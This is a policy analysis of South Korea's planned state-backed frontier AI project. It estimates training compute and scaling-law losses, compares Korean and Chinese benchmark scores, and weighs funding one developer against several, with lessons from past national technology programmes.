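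The developer could also train researchers. Doctoral students could spend part of the year on the project and the rest at their universities, with a right to publish work that does not reveal the model's main secrets. They would learn to run large experiments, which few universities can afford, and their supervisors would not lose them. The ministry could require a minimum number of these places in the December call. At 50 million won per student per year, 25 billion won would pay for 500 students for one year.

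## Whether one large effort beats several smaller ones

The ministry has justified backing a single developer mainly by citing its consultation, and has not published a calculation of how much one team would gain. A rough estimate is possible because Nvidia publishes the speed of its chips and researchers have measured how language models improve with more computation.

### The computing power of 10,000 chips

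Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP. It is the product of four numbers:

C = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Numbers with fewer bits are faster to process but less exact, which makes it harder to keep training stable. Nvidia lists a Rubin GPU's peak training speed as 4 quadrillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 quadrillion with 8-bit numbers and 35 quadrillion with 4-bit numbers.

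If 10,000 chips ran for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 35 percent of their 8-bit peak of 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, they would perform 10,000 × 17.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10⁶, or about 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Number format | 10,000 chips (FLOP) | 5,000 chips (FLOP) | 1,000 chips (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
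| 4-bit | 9.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |

Ninety days is a reasonable length for a large training run. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs last three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

The 35 percent figure is optimistic for 8-bit training. The model size, amount of text and chip hours in DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model imply that training ran at about 17 percent of the chips' 8-bit peak. At that rate, 10,000 chips would do about as much work as 5,000 chips at 35 percent. A developer with poor software could lose as much computing power as it would by splitting the cluster with a second team.

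A smaller cluster can also train for longer. A team with 5,000 chips could reach the same total in 180 days, which is slow but possible. With 1,000 chips it would need 900 days, and the model would be out of date before it was finished. So Ryu is right that 1,000 chips are too few for a run of this size, but these figures don't rule out two teams with 5,000 each.

The increase in computing power is also larger than the increase in the number of chips. Each team now receives 1,000 B200 GPUs, which are from the Blackwell generation. Rubin trains 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell with 4-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, so 10,000 Rubin chips could do the work of 35,000 Blackwell chips. Even if the ministry split them equally between two teams, each would have more than 17 times its present computing power.

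### What a smaller share would cost

The same amount of computation can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. A standard approximation is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations used in training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust that parameter.

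Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that the best balance was about 20 training tokens per parameter. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, then D = 20N, and the formula for training compute, C = 6ND, becomes C = 120N². A developer can therefore calculate the best model size from its compute.

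They also fitted an equation, called a scaling law, that predicts a model's loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later found errors in the fit and published a corrected version in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024):

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. The table applies the equation to the 8-bit figures.

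| Chips | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2.0 trillion | 40 trillion | 1.865 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 trillion | 28 trillion | 1.871 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 trillion | 13 trillion | 1.889 |

Halving the chips raises the predicted loss by 0.006, and cutting them to a tenth raises it by 0.024. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token falls by 0.6 percent in the first case and 2.4 percent in the second. The original version of the equation gives somewhat larger increases in loss, 0.010 and 0.037.

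Even differences in loss this small can have large effects on what a model can do, so a more informative comparison is with the part of the loss that a developer can still remove. Halving the chips increases that part by 13 percent, while cutting them tenfold increases it by about 50 percent. Going from ten teams to two is therefore much more valuable than going from two to one.

The equation has limits because it was fitted to models far smaller than these, which used all of their parameters on every token. Most large models now use a mixture of experts, in which only a fraction of the parameters is active for each token. For such models, N is roughly the number of active parameters, and the best balance between model size and training text is different.

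Better methods can also matter more than extra chips. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss (prediction error) of the company's models since 2022 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis of those figures by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Scaling laws would normally suggest a slowdown, since each doubling of compute reduces loss by less than the one before.

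In the equation, a tenfold cut in chips raises the loss by 0.024, about as much as OpenAI lowered its loss in a year at the old pace or in two months at the new one. The comparison is loose because OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, while the equation describes general text. Still, it suggests that a team with good ideas could overtake one with more chips.

The cause of OpenAI's acceleration is disputed. gw argues that the company neglected larger pre-training runs for two years, then applied a backlog of ordinary research and used computing power it had not needed before. If so, a Korean team could not expect the same jump from new methods alone. It would need both the research and the spare chips, which helps the case for concentrating resources on one developer.

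### Experiments, reinforcement learning and users

Loss reflects only the first phase of training. Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that, for Anthropic's models, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. In this stage, the model tries a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

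Training after pre-training can account for most of the progress. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's published figures show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the improvement came afterwards. Similarly, on a smaller scale, LG reported that eight weeks of additional training raised its K-EXAONE model's combined score on 24 tests by more than 70 percent (황, *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*, 2026). LG did this before it had any Vera Rubin chips from the new project.

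A developer needs chips for experiments as well as for final training runs. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used only a minority of its 2024 research compute for the final training runs of the models it released, and that the rest went mainly to experiments and other research. A team has to try out data mixtures and training methods on smaller models before it can risk months of work on a large one.

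A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 3.65 million chip-days a year. The 90-day run would use about a quarter of them, leaving plenty for other work. A team with 5,000 chips would need about half of its annual chip-days to train the same model, so it would have much less room to experiment or repeat a failed run. This extra room is a better argument for one cluster than the small difference in predicted loss.

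Serving users could eventually take more chips than training. A model needs about two operations per active parameter to read or write a token. If it has 200 billion active parameters and ten million people each use 20,000 tokens a day, the service needs about 500 GPUs, assuming the chips reach 5 percent of their 4-bit training peak. That rate is plausible because writing text one token at a time leaves the chips partly idle. Nvidia estimates that agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications. At that upper limit, the same users would need about 8,000 GPUs. The developer would have to buy more chips, charge enough to limit demand, or stop most of its research.

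### Chinese and American computing power

The best Chinese open-weight models seem to have needed far less pre-training compute than the Korean cluster could provide. The figures in the table are calculated with 6ND from sizes the developers published, except the one for xAI's Grok 4, which is an estimate by Epoch AI.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
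| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5, 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Not published | Not published | About 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 Vera Rubin chips, 90 days | | | 4.8 × 10²⁶ |

The Chinese company Z.ai developed GLM-5. GLM-5.2, an improved version of the same size, was the leading open-weight model in June 2026. Even 1,000 Vera Rubin chips could repeat GLM-5's pre-training in about two weeks if they ran at 35 percent of their 8-bit peak, or in about four weeks at DeepSeek's rate.

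A thousand chips might still not be enough to build such a model, because the figures leave out failed runs, experiments and most of the later training. Newer Chinese models may also have used much more compute. But the figures are evidence that Korea does not need all 10,000 chips in one place for a single run that matches the top Chinese models. If the ministry's target is the Chinese level, two teams with 5,000 chips each would both have enough for the final run.

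American developers are much further ahead. A 90-day training run on the whole Korean cluster would use about as much computing power as the training of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI expected several American data centres to reach a gigawatt in 2026. A gigawatt could run 400,000 Rubin GPUs by Nvidia's figure of 40,000 per 100 megawatts, or almost 200,000 if each chip were allotted as much power as in the Japanese project. One such site would have 20 to 40 times the computing power of the Korean cluster if it used the same chips, so combining two Korean clusters would do little to close the gap.

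### The safety threshold in the AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, its general law on AI, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its implementing decree sets special safety duties for systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP in total, use the most advanced technology, and can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The science ministry said when the law took effect that no existing model met all three conditions.

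The frontier AI project could produce a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the law. At 35 percent of the 8-bit peak, 10,000 chips would pass the threshold in 19 days and 5,000 would pass it in 38. With 16-bit numbers, 10,000 chips would take 83 days, and 5,000 would not reach it in a 90-day run. A team with 1,000 chips would not reach it in a run of that length in any format, but the law counts cumulative compute, so later training could take the model past the threshold.

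The developer would have to identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry. The ministry would then be checking the safety of a model it had promised would succeed, built by a developer in which the state owned shares. The arrangement would be more credible if the ministry asked the country's AI Safety Institute to publish its own tests of the model.

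### How Korean models score now

For the second evaluation of the national foundation model project, the ministry hired Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. The table compares the Korean scores 서 reported in August with the scores of Chinese open-weight models in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026).

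| Model | Developer | Country | Version of the index | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China | 4.1 | 51 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | South Korea | 4.1.1 | 47 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | China | 4.1 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | 4.1 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | China | 4.1 | 43 |
| Solar Open2 | Upstage | South Korea | 4.1.1 | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | South Korea | 4.1.1 | 35 |
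| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | South Korea | 4.1.1 | 31 |

The versions differ slightly, so a gap of one or two points means little. But a small Korean startup scored within four points of the leading Chinese open-weight model and above DeepSeek's, using a fraction of the chips planned for the frontier AI project. By this measure, Korea had nearly reached Ryu's target before the project began.

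The ministry then eliminated Motif. Ryu said that the company had proved its technology world-class but that evaluators had rated the model lower for usability (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). Critics suspected Motif of tuning its model to the tests. Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation, and the ministry did not count the accusation against Motif.

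The three remaining teams were 14 to 20 points behind GLM-5.2. LG has since claimed results close to those of two newer Chinese models. 황 reported that LG's K-EXAONE 2.5 scored 74.6 on a test of office automation, compared with 74.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 71.6 for GLM-5.3. On a test of software development, it scored 59.2 and DeepSeek scored 58.4. But LG ran the comparison itself with public datasets, and developers can tune a model to public questions.

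In October, version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index began basing 60 percent of the score on private questions or hidden answers and giving more weight to long practical tasks. With that change, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight one rose from 3 points to 12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 46. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, the models LG had chosen for its comparison, at only 32 each. If K-EXAONE 2.5 matches them, it is still about 14 points behind the best Chinese model. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score to 65 in November.

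Chinese models can outscore American ones on individual tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 28 percent of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 25.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The test grades changes to software by whether the project's maintainers would accept them. A Korean model could likewise be competitive in one field and far behind in others.

Korean models do not yet have an advantage in the Korean language. Researchers at Seoul National University tested models on 9,396 questions in Korean, and foreign models came first in all seven areas, as 서 reported in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'* (2026). The best foreign model led by only 3.7 percentage points in basic science but by 23.6 in common-sense reasoning. The comparison was somewhat unfair because it included LG's EXAONE 4.0 and SK Telecom's A.X 4.0, which are older than the models in the national competition.

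### Whether the ministry's target is realistic

Ryu aims for a model close to the top Chinese ones. Motif's score makes that plausible by the standard of mid-2026, and the cluster would have enough compute. The standard in 2028 is harder to judge. If the new chips arrive between October 2027 and March 2028, and the developer spends three months on pre-training and three more on later training, the model will be ready between spring and autumn 2028.

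By then the comparison will have changed several times. GLM-5.2 scored 11 points more than GLM-5.1 without being larger. A target tied to "the top Chinese open-weight model" can also move when a company changes its release plans. When version 5 of the index appeared, Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the best downloadable model scored 32 points. Releasing Kimi's weights would raise the standard to 46.

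The choice of test matters as much as the choice of rival. In an interview by 장 (2026), *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*, Artificial Analysis co-founder George Cameron said the company keeps changing its index because models keep gaining new abilities. In September, a new version of the index moved OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra up to second place in a day. A ministry that wanted to report success could choose the version or the tests on which its model did best.

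This is why Choi Kyoung-jin's demand that the government define its goal and the time it needs matters in practice. Choi told Lee that the national foundation model project had originally been meant to produce a frontier model too, so a second vague promise could end the same way. A usable target would fix the rival model, the tests and the date in advance, so that nobody would have to argue afterwards about what the target had been, even if the developer missed it. For example, the ministry could require the model to reach 90 percent of the score of the best open-weight model available on 1 January 2028, on private tests, by the end of September 2028.

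### The case for several teams

Nobody knows in advance which team will build the best model. In the first round of the ministry's evaluations, LG had the highest benchmark score, 33.6 out of 40. Seven months later, LG came last of four on the Intelligence Index, and Motif, which had joined the competition late, came first. If the ministry had chosen a single developer by test scores after the first round, it would have chosen LG and not found out how well Motif could do.

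The second round did not produce a clear favourite either. 안 reported that a different team won each part, and that first and last place were separated by 4 of 40 points on benchmarks, 2.4 of 35 in the expert evaluation and 5 of 25 among users. With gaps this small, slightly different weights could have changed the result. The ministry's decision in February may be just as close, with ten times as many chips at stake.

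The four models in the second round also varied in size, design and training strategy, according to 정's *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니* (2026). SK Telecom's had 688 billion parameters. In 안 and 서's *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (2026), Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, called a much larger model an unavoidable strategic choice but admitted that progress might look gradual at first. LG's low score does not prove that the company was wrong about size, but the score would have been a poor result for a country with only one team.

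If one large team has a 50 percent chance of reaching the target, two smaller teams need only a 29 percent chance each to match the odds that at least one succeeds, provided that they fail for unrelated reasons. With 35 percent each, those odds would be 58 percent. Korean teams would share many risks, such as late chips or a weak supply of data, so each would need more than 29 percent to match the large team. To justify backing only one team, the ministry would have to believe that splitting the chips greatly reduces a team's chances, and the scaling law gives little reason to think so for a split in two.

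Having several teams also protects the country if one team loses its leaders, quarrels with its investors or makes a serious technical mistake. Supporting an extra team can be cheap. The ministry estimated that giving a team 1,000 GPUs for six months would cost 40 billion won, or about 1 percent of the chip budget for the frontier AI project.

Finally, rivalry gives companies a reason to work fast. China's top open-weight models come from several competing firms, with Z.ai leading in June and Moonshot in October. The ministry's benchmark is therefore a product of the kind of competition that the ministry wants to move away from. However, China can support several competing developers more easily than South Korea can, because it has more money and many more researchers.

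### The case for one team

Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University told Lee in October that concentrating resources on frontier AI could be more effective. Lee Seong-yeob had made the same argument in an August column, *국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분* (2026). The column acknowledged that competition has advantages, but argued that frontier AI needs ever more chips, data, researchers and capital, and that a country that keeps dividing limited resources among several models may never reach the scale of American and Chinese ones. It questioned whether another elimination round was the best method and proposed turning the existing competition into a single continuous project that leads to frontier AI.

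The compute figures only partly support concentrating resources on one developer. Splitting the compute ten ways would be damaging, but splitting it in two would raise predicted loss only slightly. The shortage of people is a stronger reason, since Korea probably has enough experienced model builders for only one team of DeepSeek's size. Two half-staffed teams would also duplicate much of their work, such as getting thousands of chips to run together without frequent failures, and each would have fewer people to work out why a training run went wrong.

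A single developer can keep some of the benefits of competition by having two groups test different designs on small models, then giving the better design the whole cluster. This works only if the manager is willing to stop a favourite project. A company with state money and no Korean rival of its size may find it easier to put off that decision.

Lee Seong-yeob wrote in the same column that policy should aim to improve the country's AI capability rather than create a national champion, and should use competition at some stages and cooperation at others. That position is compatible with a plan in which several teams compete on small models and only one trains the large one.

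### Memory chips and the Fifth Generation computer

Korea's best-known pooled technology effort began in 1986, when the government made developing the 4-megabit DRAM a national project. This memory chip was then at the limit of what Japanese firms could make. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory, coordinated Samsung, Hyundai, Goldstar (now LG) and six universities. The participants spent $110 million over three years, of which the state paid 57 percent, according to Linsu Kim's history *Imitation to Innovation* (1997).

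Samsung had a working chip in 1988 and was the world's largest DRAM maker by 1992. But the state did not choose one developer. The three companies kept their own engineers and factories and continued to compete. Samsung also compared two memory cell designs, one built down into the silicon and one stacked in layers on top of it, before choosing the stacked design. The case supports public funding and a shared, clearly defined goal, but does little to support using a single team. Kim credits the state with a real role in the success, although Samsung was investing heavily on its own and might have succeeded without state help.

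A later episode is closer to the present plan. After the Asian financial crisis, the government pressed large business groups to merge competing divisions, and in 1999 Hyundai bought LG's memory business for about 2.6 trillion won. The combined firm was much larger but had huge debts, and it almost collapsed when memory prices fell in 2001. Its creditors rescued it, the SK group took control in 2012, and as SK Hynix it now makes the fast memory in Nvidia's GPUs. The merger might be called a success today, but it took a long time to become one and would have been called a disaster in 2002. The frontier AI project will not have as long to recover from a setback, because models go out of date much faster than chip factories.

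Japan's Fifth Generation computer project shows the danger of concentrating on one technical approach. The trade ministry launched it in 1982 to build computers for AI and spent about 54 billion yen over ten years. Eight electronics companies lent researchers to a central institute in Tokyo, which focused on logic programming, a method in which the computer draws conclusions from facts and rules. The institute built working machines and trained many researchers, but ordinary computers became faster and cheaper, and the institute's machines had few commercial users. More money for the same design would not have solved this problem, but a rival project based on ordinary processors might have.

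### Japan's Noetra

Japan is trying a pooled AI project again. On 30 June 2026 its economy ministry selected a group that includes the telecoms company SoftBank, as reported in News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. The group's company, Noetra, will build a model for robots and other machines. Its investors include Sony, NEC, Honda and 40 other companies and organisations, and most of its research team is on loan from these investors and from participating institutes, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026).

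The structure is close to what Korea is considering, but the money comes in stages. Noetra can receive up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years, with 387.3 billion yen in the first year and the rest dependent on its progress, as Chen reported in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (2026). Noetra plans to start releasing a language and reasoning model in stages from the current fiscal year, followed by a model for text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028 and one that interprets physical surroundings by fiscal 2030. This published schedule specifies the kind of model due but not how good it must be, so it would satisfy only half of Choi's demand.

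Noetra has not yet produced a result that could settle the argument. Its 27,500 Rubin GPUs are not due to start running until June 2028, and it will rent computing power from Japanese providers until then. Its chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, calls the project a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*, 2026). Calling it that is an understandable way to attract engineers and investors, but it could also make the government reluctant to withhold later payments if progress is poor.

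Korea could postpone choosing a single developer by staging its payments. The winner will probably have to spend its first months on older chips anyway. The ministry could give two teams 3,500 of those chips each, have both train small models with the same compute, and evaluate the models on the same private tests. Scaling laws would help the ministry estimate which team's method would probably work better on the full cluster. The losing team's researchers could then join the winner, though the teams would have to agree to this before the contest, while both still expected to win.

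## What the choice means for other Korean AI firms

At least eight South Korean companies have trained their own large language models, and the frontier AI project may give most of the state's new support to one of them. By early December 2026, none of the eight appeared to have said publicly whether it would apply. They have not seen the terms, so their choices in other state programmes are a better guide to their interests than their silence.

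### The three remaining teams

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage entered the last stage of the national foundation model project expecting that two of them would each get 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. The ministry estimates that six months of this support is worth 40 billion won per team, so a full year is worth about 80 billion won (about $59 million). The state's planned investment in the frontier AI project is almost 60 times that yearly amount.

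Nam reported that Ryu said in October the original offer still stood. The finalists have two options. They can apply to join the frontier AI project, with no guarantee of a place, or they can adapt their models for particular industries. Adapting is safer, because a finalist would keep control of its model and would not have to raise trillions of won. But if its 1,000 GPUs were again Nvidia B200s, it would have about one thirty-fifth of the frontier developer's computing power once the Vera Rubin chips arrived.

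The ministry has not decided whether to favour the finalists. In 이's transcript, Ryu said the older project had given the finalists expectations that the ministry should respect, and that the ministry was considering an incentive for either option. But Ryu also said the ministry had to be fair to outside companies with better technology, and that concern for two firms should not distort how it allocates the whole budget.

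Even a small preference for the finalists could decide the result. SK Telecom scored 70.6 out of 100 in the second evaluation, Upstage 69.9, LG 69.0 and Motif 65.8, according to a column by Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University. A five-point bonus would have lifted Motif above SK Telecom. If the applicants for the frontier AI project are as close, an outsider would have to be clearly better to overcome a bonus of that size. The ministry could instead use the preference only to break ties, or reward the finalists with more chips for their industry models.

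The team that loses in February will probably need the new project most, since its state support for model development will end. Only 1.6 points separated the three remaining teams in August, so each has a reason to look for partners before the February decision. SK Telecom and Upstage bid together for the cybersecurity model, which LG AI Research is building with Naver Cloud. Either pair could extend its partnership, though neither has announced plans to.

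Upstage has the most to lose from a badly designed alliance. LG and SK Telecom could lend researchers to a joint developer and still have large businesses. Upstage's main assets are its models and the people who build them, so it could become little more than a shareholder if it gave both to the joint developer. If it stayed out, it would have to compete with the joint developer for customers and staff.

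### Companies the ministry eliminated or passed over

Kakao and KT never took part in the main rounds of the competition, though the public often counts them among the teams that lost. Both failed at the presentation stage of the original selection (박, 2026, *모두의 AI, 통신·AI·클라우드·플랫폼 참전한다…탐색전 치열*). Motif also failed in the original selection, but the ministry added it as an extra team after the first eliminations.

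| Company | When it left | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kakao | August 2025 | The ministry chose five other teams after the presentations |
| KT | August 2025 | The ministry chose five other teams after the presentations |
| Naver Cloud | January 2026 | Doubts about the independence of its model |
| NC AI | January 2026 | Lowest overall score of five teams |
| Motif Technologies | August 2026 | Lowest overall score of four teams |

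Naver Cloud's elimination was the most surprising because its technology was not the problem. The dispute was over its use of trained parameters from Qwen, a model family by the Chinese company Alibaba, in a component for processing images. The decision still made investors and customers doubt Naver's competitiveness in AI, according to *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026).

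Naver has been selective since then. It stayed out of AI for All, the state programme for free public chatbots, reportedly because the schedule was tight and operators had to use other companies' models. Soon afterwards it won the cybersecurity project, in which it trains its own model from scratch. It would probably rather lead the frontier AI project than supply one part of it. It would also want to know whether the same independence rule will apply, but the ministry has not said. A strict rule would make the model more clearly Korean but stop the developer from saving time with good foreign components.

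Kakao and KT have less reason to lead. Kakao has a partnership with OpenAI that puts ChatGPT in its messenger, and KT has a partnership with Microsoft, so both can already sell strong foreign models. They could still be valuable as investors and distributors, since both have tens of millions of customers. NC AI, which belongs to the game company NCSoft, is much smaller and has worked on models for games and data for manufacturing. It would fit more easily into a consortium as a specialist.

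### Motif's objection and the stigma of elimination

Motif accepted its elimination on 18 August, then objected nine days later. It had already said it would not return for the third round whatever happened. *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (유, 2026) interpreted the change as an attempt to protect Motif's own model business.

Motif asked for the detailed scores and criteria because its model scored highest on benchmarks but lowest overall, according to Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). Motif also argued that the points did not reflect how much better its model had performed. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, according to NewsTomato's *모티프, 독파모 2차 평가서 탈락…LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존* (2026).

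A rough calculation supports the complaint about points. Motif scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and LG scored 31. If the ministry had given Motif 40 points and scaled the others in proportion, LG would have received 26.4, almost 14 points less. In the actual evaluation, only four points separated first and last place on benchmarks. Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG overall, so proportional scoring would have put it ahead.

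Another reason not to let one index decide so much was that developers can buy data aimed at its tests. AfterQuery, an American company that helps developers find and fix weak benchmark results, announced that it had been the only data partner for Motif 3, and some of the tests it mentioned were part of the index. Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, said the company had bought examples of varied agent tasks to make the model more useful, and that higher scores followed from that. The data may have been aimed at the tests and also made the model more useful. An industry source suggested that Motif publish the model's performance before and after the data was added, which would help show how far the improvement extended beyond the tests.

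The ministry published the full scores on the evening of Motif's objection. On 10 September the National IT Industry Promotion Agency rejected the objection in a notice that, 김 reported, gave no specific reasons and did not address Motif's arguments. The ministry promised to explain the decision to Motif separately.

Three weeks later Ryu admitted that the competition had "created a stigma for companies that were eliminated". Ryu said the ministry had known of this risk from the start but had needed intense competition to make up for its limited resources. An industry official had similarly told Nam that people might think the eliminated companies lacked technical ability.

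Motif's elimination does not seem to have put off all potential users of its model. Ten days later, two of the three winning consortiums in AI for All planned to use it, including one led by SK Telecom, which had just beaten Motif. Other developers could judge Motif 3 for themselves, but a hospital or a small manufacturer may find that harder and rely more on the state's verdict.

The frontier AI project could create the same problem with far more money at stake. In AI for All, the ministry kept scores and rankings secret at the applicants' request, which protected the losers. Secrecy would be harder to defend for an investment of 4.7 trillion won. The ministry could publish the winner's scores and reasons in full. It could also give each losing applicant its own assessment privately, and the right to a reasoned answer if it objects.

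### Chips for start-ups and universities

Bae wrote in September that chips were scarce when the ministry designed the older competition, but that public and private investment had since grown. According to 서, Bae wrote that the question should now be how to develop more potential rather than whom to eliminate, and that start-ups and small firms should get enough computing power. The budget does not guarantee them that computing power, because the 10,000 new GPUs are for the frontier model.

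Keimyung University professor Ko Byung-chul told Kim that the government should publish its rules for allocating GPUs early and reserve some for small firms, start-ups and university laboratories. Ko added that users need the chips at the right time and at a price they can afford. A start-up that waits six months for a free place may lose its customer.

Reserving some chips for other groups would set the frontier model back only slightly. If the ministry set aside 10 percent of the new chips, the developer would have 9,000 and could do the same training run in 100 days instead of 90. If it kept to 90 days, the part of the model's loss that more training could remove would rise by about 2 percent, according to the scaling law used to compare large and small clusters. The 1,000 reserved chips could serve 125 groups at a time, with eight GPUs each.

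Older chips would suit this reserve better than the new cluster, because small experiments do not need the cluster's expensive fast network. The ministry could reserve the 7,000 chips meant for the frontier AI project's first months, for example, once the developer returns them.

Park Ji-hwan, who heads the AI company ThinkforBL, warned that pressure for quick results could lead the government to favour large firms and institutes. Park accepted that a limited budget will leave some companies without support, but said the government should correct gaps caused by uneven distribution.

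### Customers and the AI for All service

For many smaller firms, customers matter more than chips. Kim Dong-hwan, head of the AI company 42Maru, wants the government to create early demand and judge its AI spending by how many companies grow. Ko said the state should be the "first customer" of Korean AI companies and should itself build as few public chatbots as possible. A start-up that has sold to a public office can show private customers that its product works.

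The frontier AI project's effect on a company depends on what the company sells. Motif and Upstage sell models, so a stronger state-backed model would compete with them directly. A company that sells software for hospitals or law firms can build it on almost any model. It would gain from a better Korean model if the price was low and the developer treated all customers equally, but it would lose if the developer started selling competing software.

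Public bodies would have good reasons to choose the winner's model. Its supplier would be partly state-owned, and officials could defend the choice more easily than choosing a start-up's model. Many offices also handle sensitive files on closed networks and need a version they can install themselves. To keep the market open, the ministry could ask public bodies to select services on performance and price and let each supplier decide which model to use.

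AI for All is the first large test of how the state divides this demand. It is meant to give everyone in South Korea free, unlimited use of chatbots and agents. The ministry chose three of six applicants in August, gave them a total of 512 B200 GPUs for 2026 and promised to pay part of their costs from 2027.

| Leader | Its own model | Models from other companies | Some other members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
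| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | Upstage's Solar Open 2, Motif 3, LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 | Liner, Shinhan Card, Elice Group |
| KT | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 | Upstage's Solar Pro 4, Motif 3 | Daum, Rebellions, Musinsa |
| Kakao | Kanana | LG's EXAONE and K-EXAONE 2.0 | Lunit, Shinhan Bank, FuriosaAI |

The programme is designed to spread demand across companies. At least 50 percent of the models in the service must be Korean models that meet the ministry's standard of independence, at least 30 percent must be Korean models from other companies, and no more than 20 percent may be foreign, according to 서 (2026), in *이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표⋯네이버는 불참*. The models need not come from the national foundation model project. Upstage, Motif and LG each have a place in two of the three services, and Motif and Upstage could reach many more users this way than through their own products.

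The rules would let an operator fill the 30 percent share for other companies' models with the frontier model alone and drop Motif, Upstage and LG, because the share does not have to go to several companies.

The developer's legal form also affects other Korean AI firms. If SK Telecom built the frontier model itself, at least 30 percent of the models in its service would still have to come from other Korean firms. If it owned part of a new company that built the model, the model might count as another company's, and SK Telecom could then use it for most of the service. The ministry could prevent this by counting a model as the operator's own if the operator holds shares in the model's developer, and by requiring at least two outside suppliers.

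How the ministry counts the shares would also matter. If it counts models, an operator can include a start-up's model but send it almost no questions. Counting the tokens each model processes would give the start-up's model real use and, if the operator pays by the token, bring the start-up income.

### What the winner could give back

The only return officials have clearly described is a share of any profits, but those dividends would go to the state and would not help a start-up that had lost customers to the winner.

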